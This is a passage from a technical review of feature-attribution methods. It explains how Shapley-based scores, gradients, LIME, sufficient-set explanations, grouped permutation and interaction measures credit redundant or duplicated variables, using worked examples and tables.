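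But conditional expectations also credit correlated genes that have no effect, and they still explain only one trained model. If the lasso missed a gene that was unrelated to any of the genes it kept, that gene would score zero. Chen and colleagues got some of the same benefit by switching from the lasso to an elastic net, which spread the weight across correlated genes, so even independent draws credited more of them.

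The choice between independent draws and conditional expectations depends on the question. Independent draws show which inputs the model's output responds to, while conditional expectations show which variables carry information about that output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) also treats them as answers to different questions and calls the choice unsettled.

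### What common software does by default

Many users never choose between the two. Lundberg and Lee, whose 2017 SHAP paper popularised Shapley values in machine learning, defined v(S) with conditional expectations but approximated them with independent draws in KernelSHAP, their version for arbitrary models.

According to SHAP's documentation, since version 0.47 the software has by default used independent draws for tree models if the user provides a background dataset. Otherwise it uses a method called "tree path dependent". Gnasso's statement that recent releases default to independent draws is therefore true only when the user provides such a dataset. shapiq, another Python library, uses the path-dependent method for trees unless the user chooses otherwise.

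The path-dependent method runs a case down the tree. At each test on a hidden variable, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases took each one. This uses some information about how the variables vary together, but only what is stored in the tree. Kumar and colleagues note that the method cannot credit a variable that the trees never test. If a tree tests only x1, an exact copy x2 scores zero, as it would with independent draws.

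Estimating conditional expectations generally requires specialised software, such as the R package shapr. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls independent draws the most common way to fill in hidden variables, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional expectations as standard. A published "SHAP value" is therefore hard to interpret unless its authors state which method they used.

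### Dividing accuracy: SAGE and SPVIM

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides up a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, rather than a single prediction as the methods so far do. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) define v(S) as how much the error falls when the model is given the variables in S, compared with always outputting the average prediction. They fill in the variables outside S with conditional expectations, so exact copies always score equally.

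If the model is the best possible and the error measure is log loss, v(S) is the information that S carries about the class. SAGE then gives the same scores as Louppe's totally randomized trees, so his results about copies also apply to SAGE.

In practice, the SAGE algorithm uses independent draws instead of conditional distributions, which are hard to estimate. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the variables' information less. The substitution can completely change the scores of copied variables.

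Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define v(S) as the accuracy of the best possible model that uses only the variables in S. Their "Shapley population variable importance measure" (SPVIM) therefore does not need to fill in the variables left out. As with LOCO, estimating v(S) involves retraining, and the score does not describe any particular model.

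To compare the methods, let the outcome equal X1, let X2 be an exact copy, and let the trained model return x1. With squared error, the scores as multiples of the outcome's variance are:

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE with conditional expectations | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SAGE with independent draws | 1 | 0 |
| SPVIM | 1/2 | 1/2 |

SPVIM also avoids LOCO's low scores for near-copies. In the earlier example of two thermometers, each scores 0.909 when it is added first and 0.043, its LOCO score, when it is added second. SPVIM averages these and gives each thermometer 0.476.

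However, two unrelated variables that each explained 47.6% of the variance would get the same SPVIM scores as the two thermometers. Dropping one of the unrelated variables would remove half the explained variance, while dropping one thermometer removes very little. We therefore cannot tell from SPVIM scores alone whether a variable is replaceable.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes the same point about Shapley values that divide credit among whole models. A model that others could fully replace can still get a positive score. Zheng and Raskutti show that this also holds for variables. Their MinShap and another measure, marginal contribution importance, both replace the average over orders with another summary.

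Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to SAGE because it gives credit to variables that are only correlated with the ones that matter. It therefore fails their requirement that a variable score zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others. They add that SAGE gives most variables some importance, which makes the list hard to use.

Williamson and Feng also provide confidence intervals for SPVIM. Training a model on every subset of variables would be impossible when there are many, so they sample subsets with probabilities that match the Shapley weights and increase the number of sampled subsets in proportion to the number of cases. Their intervals account for uncertainty from both the limited number of cases and the sampling of subsets. When they estimated which hospital measurements predict deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar scores, as one would hope when the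 quantity being estimated does not depend on the model.

Gnasso has since derived intervals for a conditional version of SAGE that divides the variance of a model's output. In simulations with five independent variables and 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. The theory assumes the variables have a continuous joint density, which rules out exact copies because the paired values of a variable and its copy all lie on a line.

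## Gradients, local surrogates and sufficient subsets for single predictions

Even estimating Shapley values from a sample of orders is slow for models with many inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a 100 × 100 image, where adding the 10,000 pixels in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. For neural networks, gradients are much faster to compute. The gradient lists the derivative of the output with respect to each variable, which is how fast the output changes as that variable moves slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives.

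### Zero gradients at a ceiling

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show how gradients can miss redundant inputs. Their example is a tiny network that computes

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the output is at its ceiling of 1. A small change in either variable leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged, so both derivatives are zero. This flattening of the output is called saturation. Removing one variable at a time also gives zeros, as it did for (1 OR 1), because either variable alone keeps the output at 1. Multiplying each derivative by the variable's value, a common variant, still gives zero.

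Saturation affects gradients more often than it affects removal. At (0.8, 0.8), the derivatives are still zero, but removing one variable lowers the output from 1 to 0.8. The derivative can be zero even for an important variable that has no substitute. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(1, x) at x = 2. The derivative there is zero, but x is the only input, and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

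Most classifiers also saturate, because they convert a score into a probability that levels off near 0 and 1. With the usual logistic formula, the derivative of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the log-odds. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so every variable looks less important when the probability is near 0 or 1. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids this problem, but saturation inside the network can still hide a variable's importance.

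### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The score of variable i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

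For min(1, x1 + x2) with a baseline of (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 1/2, where the sum reaches 1, and 0 after that, so each variable scores 1/2. As with Shapley values, the scores always add up to the total change in output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. With k variables in the sum, all equal to 1, each scores 1/k, the same as its Shapley value.

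The two methods agree here because the variables have equal values. But at (3, 1), either variable alone still reaches the ceiling, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The straight line now reaches the ceiling at α = 1/4, so integrated gradients give x1 a score of 3/4 and x2 a score of 1/4.

Integrated gradients can give a near-copy no credit. Suppose the network returns the larger of two inputs, as the max-pooling layers of image networks do, and the inputs are 1 and 0.99. The first input is larger all along the line from the baseline (0, 0), so it scores 1 and the second scores 0. Their Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar case, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients give all the credit to x1 and Shapley values split it equally. They consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

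Integrated gradients also depend on how the model divides weight between exact copies. For the three models compared earlier, x1, ½x1 + ½x2 and 10x1 − 9x2, the scores at (1, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0) are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (10, −9). The copies are equal all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but each derivative measures how the output would change if one copy moved without the other.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1):

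| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each variable is 0 or 1 equally often, the average case is (0.5, 0.5). Using this as the baseline gives both variables a score of zero, because the output there is already at its ceiling. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, such as a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline according to what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled versions of the sequence.

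Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also needs a baseline. It passes the difference between each unit's actual and baseline values back through the network, whereas a gradient method passes back derivatives. In their example, each input again gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

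Another approach is to approximate the model near one case with a simpler model, called a local surrogate. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any classifier. To explain the classification of a text, LIME:

1. makes thousands of altered texts by deleting random subsets of the words;
2. runs the classifier on each one;
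3. gives more weight to the altered texts that are closer to the original;
4. fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present.

The slope for each word is its score. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Because LIME hides several variables at once, it sometimes hides all but one copy of a variable. We can calculate how much credit each copy gets as a result. Suppose k variables are interchangeable, so that the output is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that each variable is present or hidden with equal probability, independently of the others, and that every sample has the same weight. Because the variables are hidden independently, the least-squares slope for a variable is the average output when it is present minus the average output when it is hidden.

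When the variable is present, the output is always 1. When it is hidden, the output is 0 only if the other k − 1 variables are hidden too, which has probability 1/2^(k−1). The slope is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/2^(k−1)) = 1/2^(k−1)

Each slope is 1/2 for two copies and 1/16 for five, compared with a Shapley value of 1/k. The five slopes add up to only 5/16, although the variables together raise the output from 0 to 1. An intercept of 0.81 compensates for the small slopes, so the fitted line predicts 0.81 when all five variables are hidden, although the true output is 0.

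A much weaker variable can therefore outrank the copies. If five copies jointly contribute 0.9 and a separate word contributes 0.1, the slope is 0.056 for each copy and 0.1 for the word. The Shapley values are 0.18 for each copy and 0.1 for the word, which reverses the ranking.

The Banzhaf value is also 1/2^(k−1). It averages what a variable adds to every subset of the other variables, weighting each subset equally. The Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large subsets, and a copy gets its credit from the smallest ones. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), one-at-a-time removal, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value all correspond to LIME with particular sample weights and no penalty.

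LIME's default settings for text give a different figure. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that the software first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. It deletes nearly all the words more often than independent coin flips would, so a copy is more often the only one left. In a long text, the paper's formulas imply that each of k interchangeable words scores 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)) if all samples have equal weight. The default weights reduce this score because they favour samples with few deletions. A sample missing half its words has a weight of about 0.5, and one missing 90% has about 0.02.

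| Interchangeable words | Shapley value | Independent masks, equal weights | LIME's sampling, equal weights | LIME's sampling, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.007 |

If the weights favour the original text even more strongly, the score approaches the one obtained by removing one word at a time, which is zero for each of these words. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the setting that controls the weights, and they give an example of a word whose score changes sign as the setting varies.

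LIME also penalises large slopes. Mardaoui and Garreau find this penalty negligible with the default 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words, but *GLIME* (2023) shows that it can dominate when most samples have tiny weights, shrinking all the slopes towards zero. Limiting the number of variables in the explanation can matter more. Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso to keep only K variables. LIME hides the copies separately, so they are no longer identical in its samples, and the lasso has no reason to pick one arbitrarily. But the copies' slopes are small, so a short list may leave out all of them.

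Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the linear model fits. A poor fit can be a sign of redundancy. With independent masks and equal weights, the linear model explains two thirds of the variance in the output when there are two copies and 16% when there are five. Other kinds of interaction can also cause a poor fit, so a user would still have to find out which variables are interchangeable.

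### Sets of values that settle a prediction

An explanation can list values that guarantee the prediction instead of scoring variables. A set of values is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other variables take. It is minimal if dropping any value from it breaks that guarantee. For x1 OR x2 at (1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x1} and {x2}, which shows directly that either variable can replace the other.

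We can also ask which variables would have to change to alter the prediction, and here both would. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva) uses a known link between the two kinds of explanation. Every minimal change shares at least one variable with every minimal sufficient set. A complete list of either kind therefore determines the other.

| Prediction | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal changes |
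|---|---|---|
| x1 OR x2 at (1, 1) | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| x1 AND x2 at (1, 1) | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |
| A1 AND (A2 = A3) at (0, 0, 1) | {A1}, {A2, A3} | {A1, A2}, {A1, A3} |
| Majority of three variables at (1, 1, 1) | Any two | Any two |

Changing a variable alone can alter the prediction only if that variable is in every minimal sufficient set. No variable meets this condition in the first, third and fourth rows, which is why methods such as EXPLAIN give only zeros there. The sets also give a version of strong and weak relevance for single predictions. A variable in every set is indispensable, one in only some sets has a substitute, and one in none is irrelevant.

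Many tools report just one set. A typical algorithm starts with all the values and goes through the variables in some order, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the prediction. For x1 OR x2, an algorithm that tries to drop x1 first succeeds, then has to keep x2 and reports {x2}. The opposite order gives {x1}. Both reports are correct, but either could mislead an auditor. If x1 is an applicant's sex and x2 is a variable that stands in for it, a report of {x2} doesn't show that sex alone would have produced the same decision. Asking for the smallest set doesn't solve this. In the third row of the table, the smallest set is {A1}, which leaves out A2 and A3.

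The path a case takes through a decision tree has a similar limitation, since it can omit a substitute variable or include an unnecessary value. If a tree for x1 OR x2 tests x1 first, the path for (1, 1) stops after that test and omits x2. The path for (0, 1) includes both x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, although Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva point out in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) that x2 = 1 is enough.

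These guarantees cover every possible combination of inputs, including those that never occur in real data. In the fourth row of the table, if the three variables are exact copies, any one of them determines the prediction for real cases. A sufficient set still needs two, because the guarantee also covers the impossible input (1, 0, 0). Similarly, if a model returns x2 and ignores its copy x1, the only minimal sufficient set is {x2}. Restricting the guarantee to cases that can occur would make {x1} a minimal sufficient set too. Shapley values involve the same choice, between independent draws and conditional expectations.

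### Counting and listing the sets

One can turn the sets back into scores by counting how many contain each variable. Radja, Djouadi and Tabia (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis*, do this for classifiers that can give a case several labels. They build a table of cases, attributes and predicted labels, extract the smallest sets of attributes that lead to each label, and score each attribute partly by how often it appears in these sets. They tested the method on Stack Overflow posts, Yelp reviews and aviation safety reports.

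Reporting only how often each variable appears in the minimal sufficient sets brings back the dilution problem. Suppose a prediction requires u and any one of five copies. There are then five minimal sufficient sets, and u appears in all of them, but each copy appears in only one. With ten copies, each would appear in only a tenth of the sets. The full list of sets shows that the copies are interchangeable, but the 10% figure does not, because a variable that matters only in some unusual combination could have the same figure.

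Izza and colleagues prove that finding one minimal sufficient set for a decision tree takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies classifiers that add up one term per variable and compare the total with a threshold. When each variable takes one of a few known values, finding a smallest sufficient set for these classifiers is also fast. One can calculate how far each variable could push the total towards the other class, then fix the variables that could push it furthest first. If the variables are continuous and each term is a neural network or a boosted set of trees, the problem becomes computationally hard.

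There may be too many minimal sufficient sets to list in practice. Suppose a prediction requires at least one variable from each of 20 pairs, and all 40 variables are present. Each minimal sufficient set contains one variable from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million. But there are only 20 minimal changes, each of which removes both members of a pair, so listing the changes describes the redundancy far more compactly. For a decision tree, the changes are also easier to compute. Each path to a different prediction supplies at most one minimal change, so an algorithm can list them all in polynomial time. To list all the sufficient sets, *On Explaining Decision Trees* relies on repeated calls to a solver for NP-hard problems.

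### Repeated words and passages

Text is full of redundancy, but how much of it affects an explanation depends on what counts as a variable. In LIME's text version, each distinct word is one variable. If "good" appears ten times in a review, LIME deletes all ten occurrences together, so repetition doesn't reduce the word's score. Synonyms are still separate variables, so if a review calls a film "awful", "dreadful" and "terrible", LIME may give each word a low score even though together they determine the prediction.

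The same problem arises with whole passages when language models answer questions from documents. A financial report may state the year's profit in a chart, a table and a summary. To find the source of an answer, researchers often hide one passage and check whether the answer changes. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this test fails. In a random sample of questions about long documents, about a fifth needed a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source.

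For the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 59 facts with copies and 98 control facts that seemed to appear only once. Each model received six pages, always including a copy if there was one. The researchers then covered either the marked source or every known statement of the fact. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Fact with copies, marked source hidden | Fact with copies, all known copies hidden | Control fact, marked source hidden |
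|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked source was hidden but not when all the copies were. For these answers, hiding one passage would wrongly suggest that the model didn't need the fact from the document. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose the facts for the test. Some answers also stayed correct because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo, which makes the measured effect smaller.

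Yuan and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which works much like LIME. It hides random parts of the context and fits a sparse linear model to the results. When a fact had copies, the marked source scored about a third as much as a control fact's source, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together scored about as much as a control fact's single source. The derivation above would predict roughly this for small numbers of copies, since each copy's slope is 1/2 when there are two and 1/4 when there are three.

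A score based only on unique information gives the opposite result. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each passage by what it adds once the rest of the context is known. They argue that an instruction repeated five times should not look five times as important. When two people give the same directions, as in their introductory example, they want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none. But like LOCO, their method gives exact duplicates a score of zero. They also say that adding redundant text leaves the original passages' scores unchanged, which cannot be true when the added text duplicates a useful passage.

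Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether one passage is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact, and which statement of the fact the model used. Hiding passages can answer the first two, but even hiding every copy cannot show which statement the model used.

The model's memory can also act as a copy of a passage, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing passages can distinguish claims that come from retrieved documents from those that come from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, tested on one of the models with 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.507. The paper attributes these weak results to redundancy among the passages and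 the model's memory.

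## Scoring groups and separating shared from unique signal

If a model can rely on one copy of a variable when the other is hidden, we can hide both to measure their full importance as a pair. But someone has to decide which variables to group, and the total doesn't show how much of the signal they share and how much is unique to each.

### Shuffling a group together

To compute permutation importance for a group, we shuffle all its columns in the same order, so that each case gets the whole group's values from one other case. Suppose a linear model has two copies of X, each with weight b/2. Replacing x with x′ in both copies changes the prediction by b(x′ − x). The average squared error therefore rises by 2b²Var(X), the same score a single variable with weight b would get.

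Shuffling the two columns independently gives a lower score. The replacements x′ and x″ come from different cases, so the prediction changes by b(½x′ + ½x″ − x). The average square of this change is b²(¼ + ¼ + 1)Var(X).

| What we shuffle | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.5b²Var(X) |
| Both copies, independently | 1.5b²Var(X) |
| Both copies, in the same order | 2b²Var(X) |

With k copies, independent shuffling gives b²(1 + 1/k)Var(X), which approaches half the correct total. It also creates cases in which the copies disagree.

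Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, proved a general version of this result. If the model adds a function of the group to a function of the other variables, the group's score is twice the variance of the group's contribution. For two variables with variance 1, weights w1 and w2 and correlation c, that is

2(w1² + w2² + 2c·w1·w2)

The individual scores add up to only 2(w1² + w2²), which is less than the group score when the correlation is positive and the weights have the same sign. For 16 variables with correlations of 0.9 with each other and covariances of 0.9 with the outcome, the formula gives a group score of 1.79, while the individual scores add up to 0.12. When Gregorutti and colleagues trained forests on similar data, adding variables raised the group score and lowered the sum of the individual scores.

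A group can also score lower than each of its members. Take the earlier example, where everyone gains or loses exactly 1 kg and a model predicts the change by subtracting January weight from February weight. Shuffling January alone raises the squared error by 200, and shuffling February alone raises it by 202. Shuffling both together raises it by only 2, because each replacement pair still differs by 1 kg.

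Gregorutti and colleagues compare groups of different sizes by dividing each group's score by its number of variables. This favours short lists when selecting variables, but it brings back the dilution that grouping was meant to remove, because a group of ten copies would get a tenth of the score that one copy would get alone.

The same stability appears in additive models, which add up a separate function of each variable. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* describes a 2025 experiment in which the outcome depended on one variable, and a second variable was a noisy version of the first. The pair's total importance stayed the same at every correlation, and each variable got half of it when the two were perfectly correlated.

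### Choosing the groups

Sometimes the groups are obvious, such as all the readings from one medical device or all the indicators that encode one category. But whole groups can duplicate each other too. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten variables. Group A measured a hidden quantity U, group B consisted of near-copies of group A, and group C measured an unrelated quantity V. The outcome was 2U + V plus a little noise. They scored the groups in several ways using a support vector machine:

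| Group | Shuffle the group | Retrain without it | Train on it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| B | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| C | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Removing either A or B alone and retraining made no difference, although both carried a stronger signal than C. To find out which combinations were enough, Au and colleagues started with no groups and repeatedly added the one that reduced the error most. In 100 repetitions, they added A first 46 times and B first 54 times, and always added C second. Adding whichever of A or B remained reduced the error by more than 0.001 in only 15 repetitions.

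Without prior knowledge, one can form groups by clustering. The usual algorithm starts with every variable in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off can change which variables look important. Suppose a model returns X1 + X2 + X3 + 1.5X4, where all four variables have variance 1 and X4 is independent of the rest. The correlations are 0.95 between X1 and X2, 0.85 between X2 and X3, and 0.75 between X1 and X3. If groups merge whenever the average correlation between their members is above the cut-off, the scores are:

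| Cut-off | Group permutation importance |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | X4: 4.5; X1, X2 and X3: 2 each |
| 0.90 | {X1, X2}: 7.8; X4: 4.5; X3: 2 |
| 0.70 | {X1, X2, X3}: 16.2; X4: 4.5 |

X4 is the most important variable at the strictest cut-off, while X3 goes from last place to membership of the top group.

A cut-off may not correspond to a fixed correlation. Scikit-learn's breast cancer example measures the distance between two variables as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. It then merges groups by Ward's method, in which the distance between groups also depends on their size, and stops at a distance of 1. Two single variables are never more than 1 apart, so in a dataset with only two variables this cut-off would group them even if they were unrelated. But two groups, each containing four exact copies of one variable, would merge only if the correlation between the groups was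 at least 0.5.

Clustering on pairwise correlations also misses variables that are redundant only with a combination of others. Suppose an exam has ten sections, the section scores are independent with equal variance, and the data also include the total. The total's correlation with each section is only 0.32, so most cut-offs would leave all eleven variables separate. Yet any ten of them determine the eleventh, so each has a retraining importance of zero. Predicting each variable from all the others would reveal the redundancy. A linear regression would be enough for the exam, but not for a variable that is the XOR of two others.

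Hierarchical testing avoids choosing a single cut-off. It tests whether the largest group in the tree of merged groups adds information, then moves down to smaller groups as long as they pass. If the only useful variable has an exact copy, the test reports the pair but neither copy by itself. But the tree still comes from pairwise correlations, so it may put the exam total and the sections on different branches.

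*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) extends conditional permutation to groups by redrawing a whole group given the variables outside it. Copies inside the group then can't hide each other's importance, but a copy left outside still reduces the group's score to zero. In the paper's tests, the method controlled false positives even when the groups were highly correlated.

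### Shapley and Owen values for groups

We can also treat each group as a single player when calculating Shapley values. In the earlier example with three copies worth 0.6 together and a separate variable worth 0.3, the group of copies gets 0.6 and ranks first. Grouping also reduces computation because five groups have only 32 subsets, no matter how many variables they contain.

The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, also divides each group's credit among its members. It averages each variable's contribution over all orders that keep the members of each group together. In the earlier diagnosis example, a′ is a copy of the blood test a, and b is a scan. If the groups are {a, a′} and {b}, the four permitted orders are (a, a′, b), (a′, a, b), (b, a, a′) and (b, a′, a).

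| | Either test is enough | Both tests are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of a, a′ and b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Group Shapley values of {a, a′} and {b} | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Owen values of a, a′ and b | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |

With the Owen value, copying the blood test no longer changes the scan's credit. Each copy gets only half the blood test's credit, so a ranking of single variables would still put both below the scan.

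The result depends on having the right groups. Suppose a, b and a third test c carry different information and a diagnosis needs all three. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If someone wrongly groups a with c, a and c get Owen values of 1/4 each, and b gets 1/2.

Au and colleagues suggest measuring complex interactions across groups by subtracting the sum of the members' individual Shapley values from the group's Shapley value. In the table, that difference is −1/6 when either test is enough and +1/6 when both are needed. Both differences come entirely from adding a copy, so a nonzero value may reflect redundancy.

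### Removing variables in pairs

Removing variables in pairs can help find redundant variables without choosing groups in advance. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, compare what happens when a model loses two variables separately and together. If Δ1 and Δ2 are the LOCO scores of two variables and Δ12 is the rise in error after retraining without both, then

iLOCO = Δ1 + Δ2 − Δ12

A strongly negative result means that the pair matters but each variable can largely replace the other. A positive result means that the variables work better together than their separate contributions would suggest. For squared error and outcomes with variance 1:

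| Example | Δ1 | Δ2 | Δ12 | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Two thermometers with noise variance 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.95 | −0.87 |
| Two independent, equally useful variables | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| January and February weights, predicting the change | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The two weights are highly correlated, but their iLOCO score is positive because neither can replace the other.

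Little and colleagues tested iLOCO on a linear outcome with ten variables. The first two had equal weights and a correlation of either 0.3 or 0.9. iLOCO succeeded if it gave this pair the most negative score, and LOCO succeeded if it gave the two variables the highest individual scores. As the weights increased, iLOCO found the pair consistently while LOCO often failed, especially at the higher correlation.

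The test was easy for iLOCO because the other pairs were uncorrelated and did not interact, so their true scores were zero. If the two correlated variables each have variance 1 and weight β, and their correlation is r, their iLOCO score is −2β²r(1 + r), which is −0.78β² at r = 0.3 and −3.42β² at r = 0.9. LOCO, by contrast, had to rank these two variables above other useful ones.

A positive score also does not always mean that the model contains an interaction. At r = −0.5, the formula gives a score of +0.5β² even though the outcome is a simple sum. The main text of *iLOCO* describes the score under squared error as proportional to the interaction term, but its appendix derives an extra term, −2 times the product of the two variables' separate effects. Correlation makes that product nonzero on average. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) splits a LOCO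 score into the variable's standalone contribution, interactions, and dependence between variables. In data on wine quality, it found that residual sugar and density were positively correlated but had opposite effects, which cancelled unless the model had both as inputs.

Larger groups cause a more serious problem. If a signal has three exact copies, removing any two leaves the third, so every pair has an iLOCO score of zero. Little and colleagues extend the method to three variables by adding the scores for removing each variable alone, subtracting the scores for removing each pair, and adding the score for removing all three. For three copies of a one-bit signal, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. But if the class is the XOR of three independent bits, removing one, two or all three loses the whole bit, and the result is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The score is therefore the same whether any one variable is enough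 or all three are needed.

Retraining for every pair is slow, so Little and colleagues also offer a faster version that uses an ensemble of small models, as MPLOCO does. With 10,000 cases and 500 variables, it took 194 seconds on 11 processors, compared with 5,481 seconds for retraining. Two older interaction measures took more than six days with only 1,000 cases and 100 variables.

The fast version also handles exact copies poorly, as MPLOCO does. In the earlier MPLOCO example, where each copy scored 0.23, the pair scores 0.59, so the iLOCO score is −0.13 instead of −1. Little and colleagues provide confidence intervals and checked their coverage using uncorrelated variables.

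### Unique, shared and joint information

Partial information decomposition tries to measure redundancy and interaction separately. It divides the information that two variables carry about the class into four parts: information unique to each variable, information they share, and joint information, or synergy, which is available only from the combination. If I1 and I2 are the amounts of information the variables carry alone, and I12 is the amount they carry together, then

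I1 = unique1 + shared

I2 = unique2 + shared

I12 = unique1 + unique2 + shared + joint

For two copies of a one-bit class, all three totals are 1 bit. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives unique2 + joint = 0. If no part can be negative, both must be zero, so the shared part is 1 bit by the second equation. For exclusive-or (XOR), I1 and I2 are zero, so the unique and shared parts are zero and the whole bit is joint.

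Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

I1 + I2 − I12 = shared − joint

With log loss and no other variables, this is iLOCO with the opposite sign. A single interaction score therefore shows only the difference between shared and joint information, and the two can cancel. For example, suppose s, p and q are independent coin flips. X1 records s and p, X2 records s and q, and the class is the pair (s, p XOR q), so there are four classes. Both variables contain s, while p XOR q is available only by combining X1 and X2.

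| Example | I1 | I2 | I12 | Shared − joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One shared bit and one XOR bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Two independent bits, both part of the class | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same three totals, although the variables share a bit in one and nothing in the other. The totals give only three equations for four unknown parts, which is too few to determine them. Moving some information from each unique part into the shared and joint parts leaves all three totals unchanged. Solving for the parts requires a fourth rule, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

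The disagreement affects ordinary near-copies. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) considers two readings of a binary class, each wrong 10% of the time independently of the other. Each reading carries 0.531 bits about the class, and the two together carry 0.742. Under the BROJA rule (named after its authors' initials), unique information can depend only on how each variable relates to the class on its own. The two readings relate to it in the same way, so neither has unique information. BROJA therefore counts 0.531 bits as shared and the other 0.211 as available only from both readings together.

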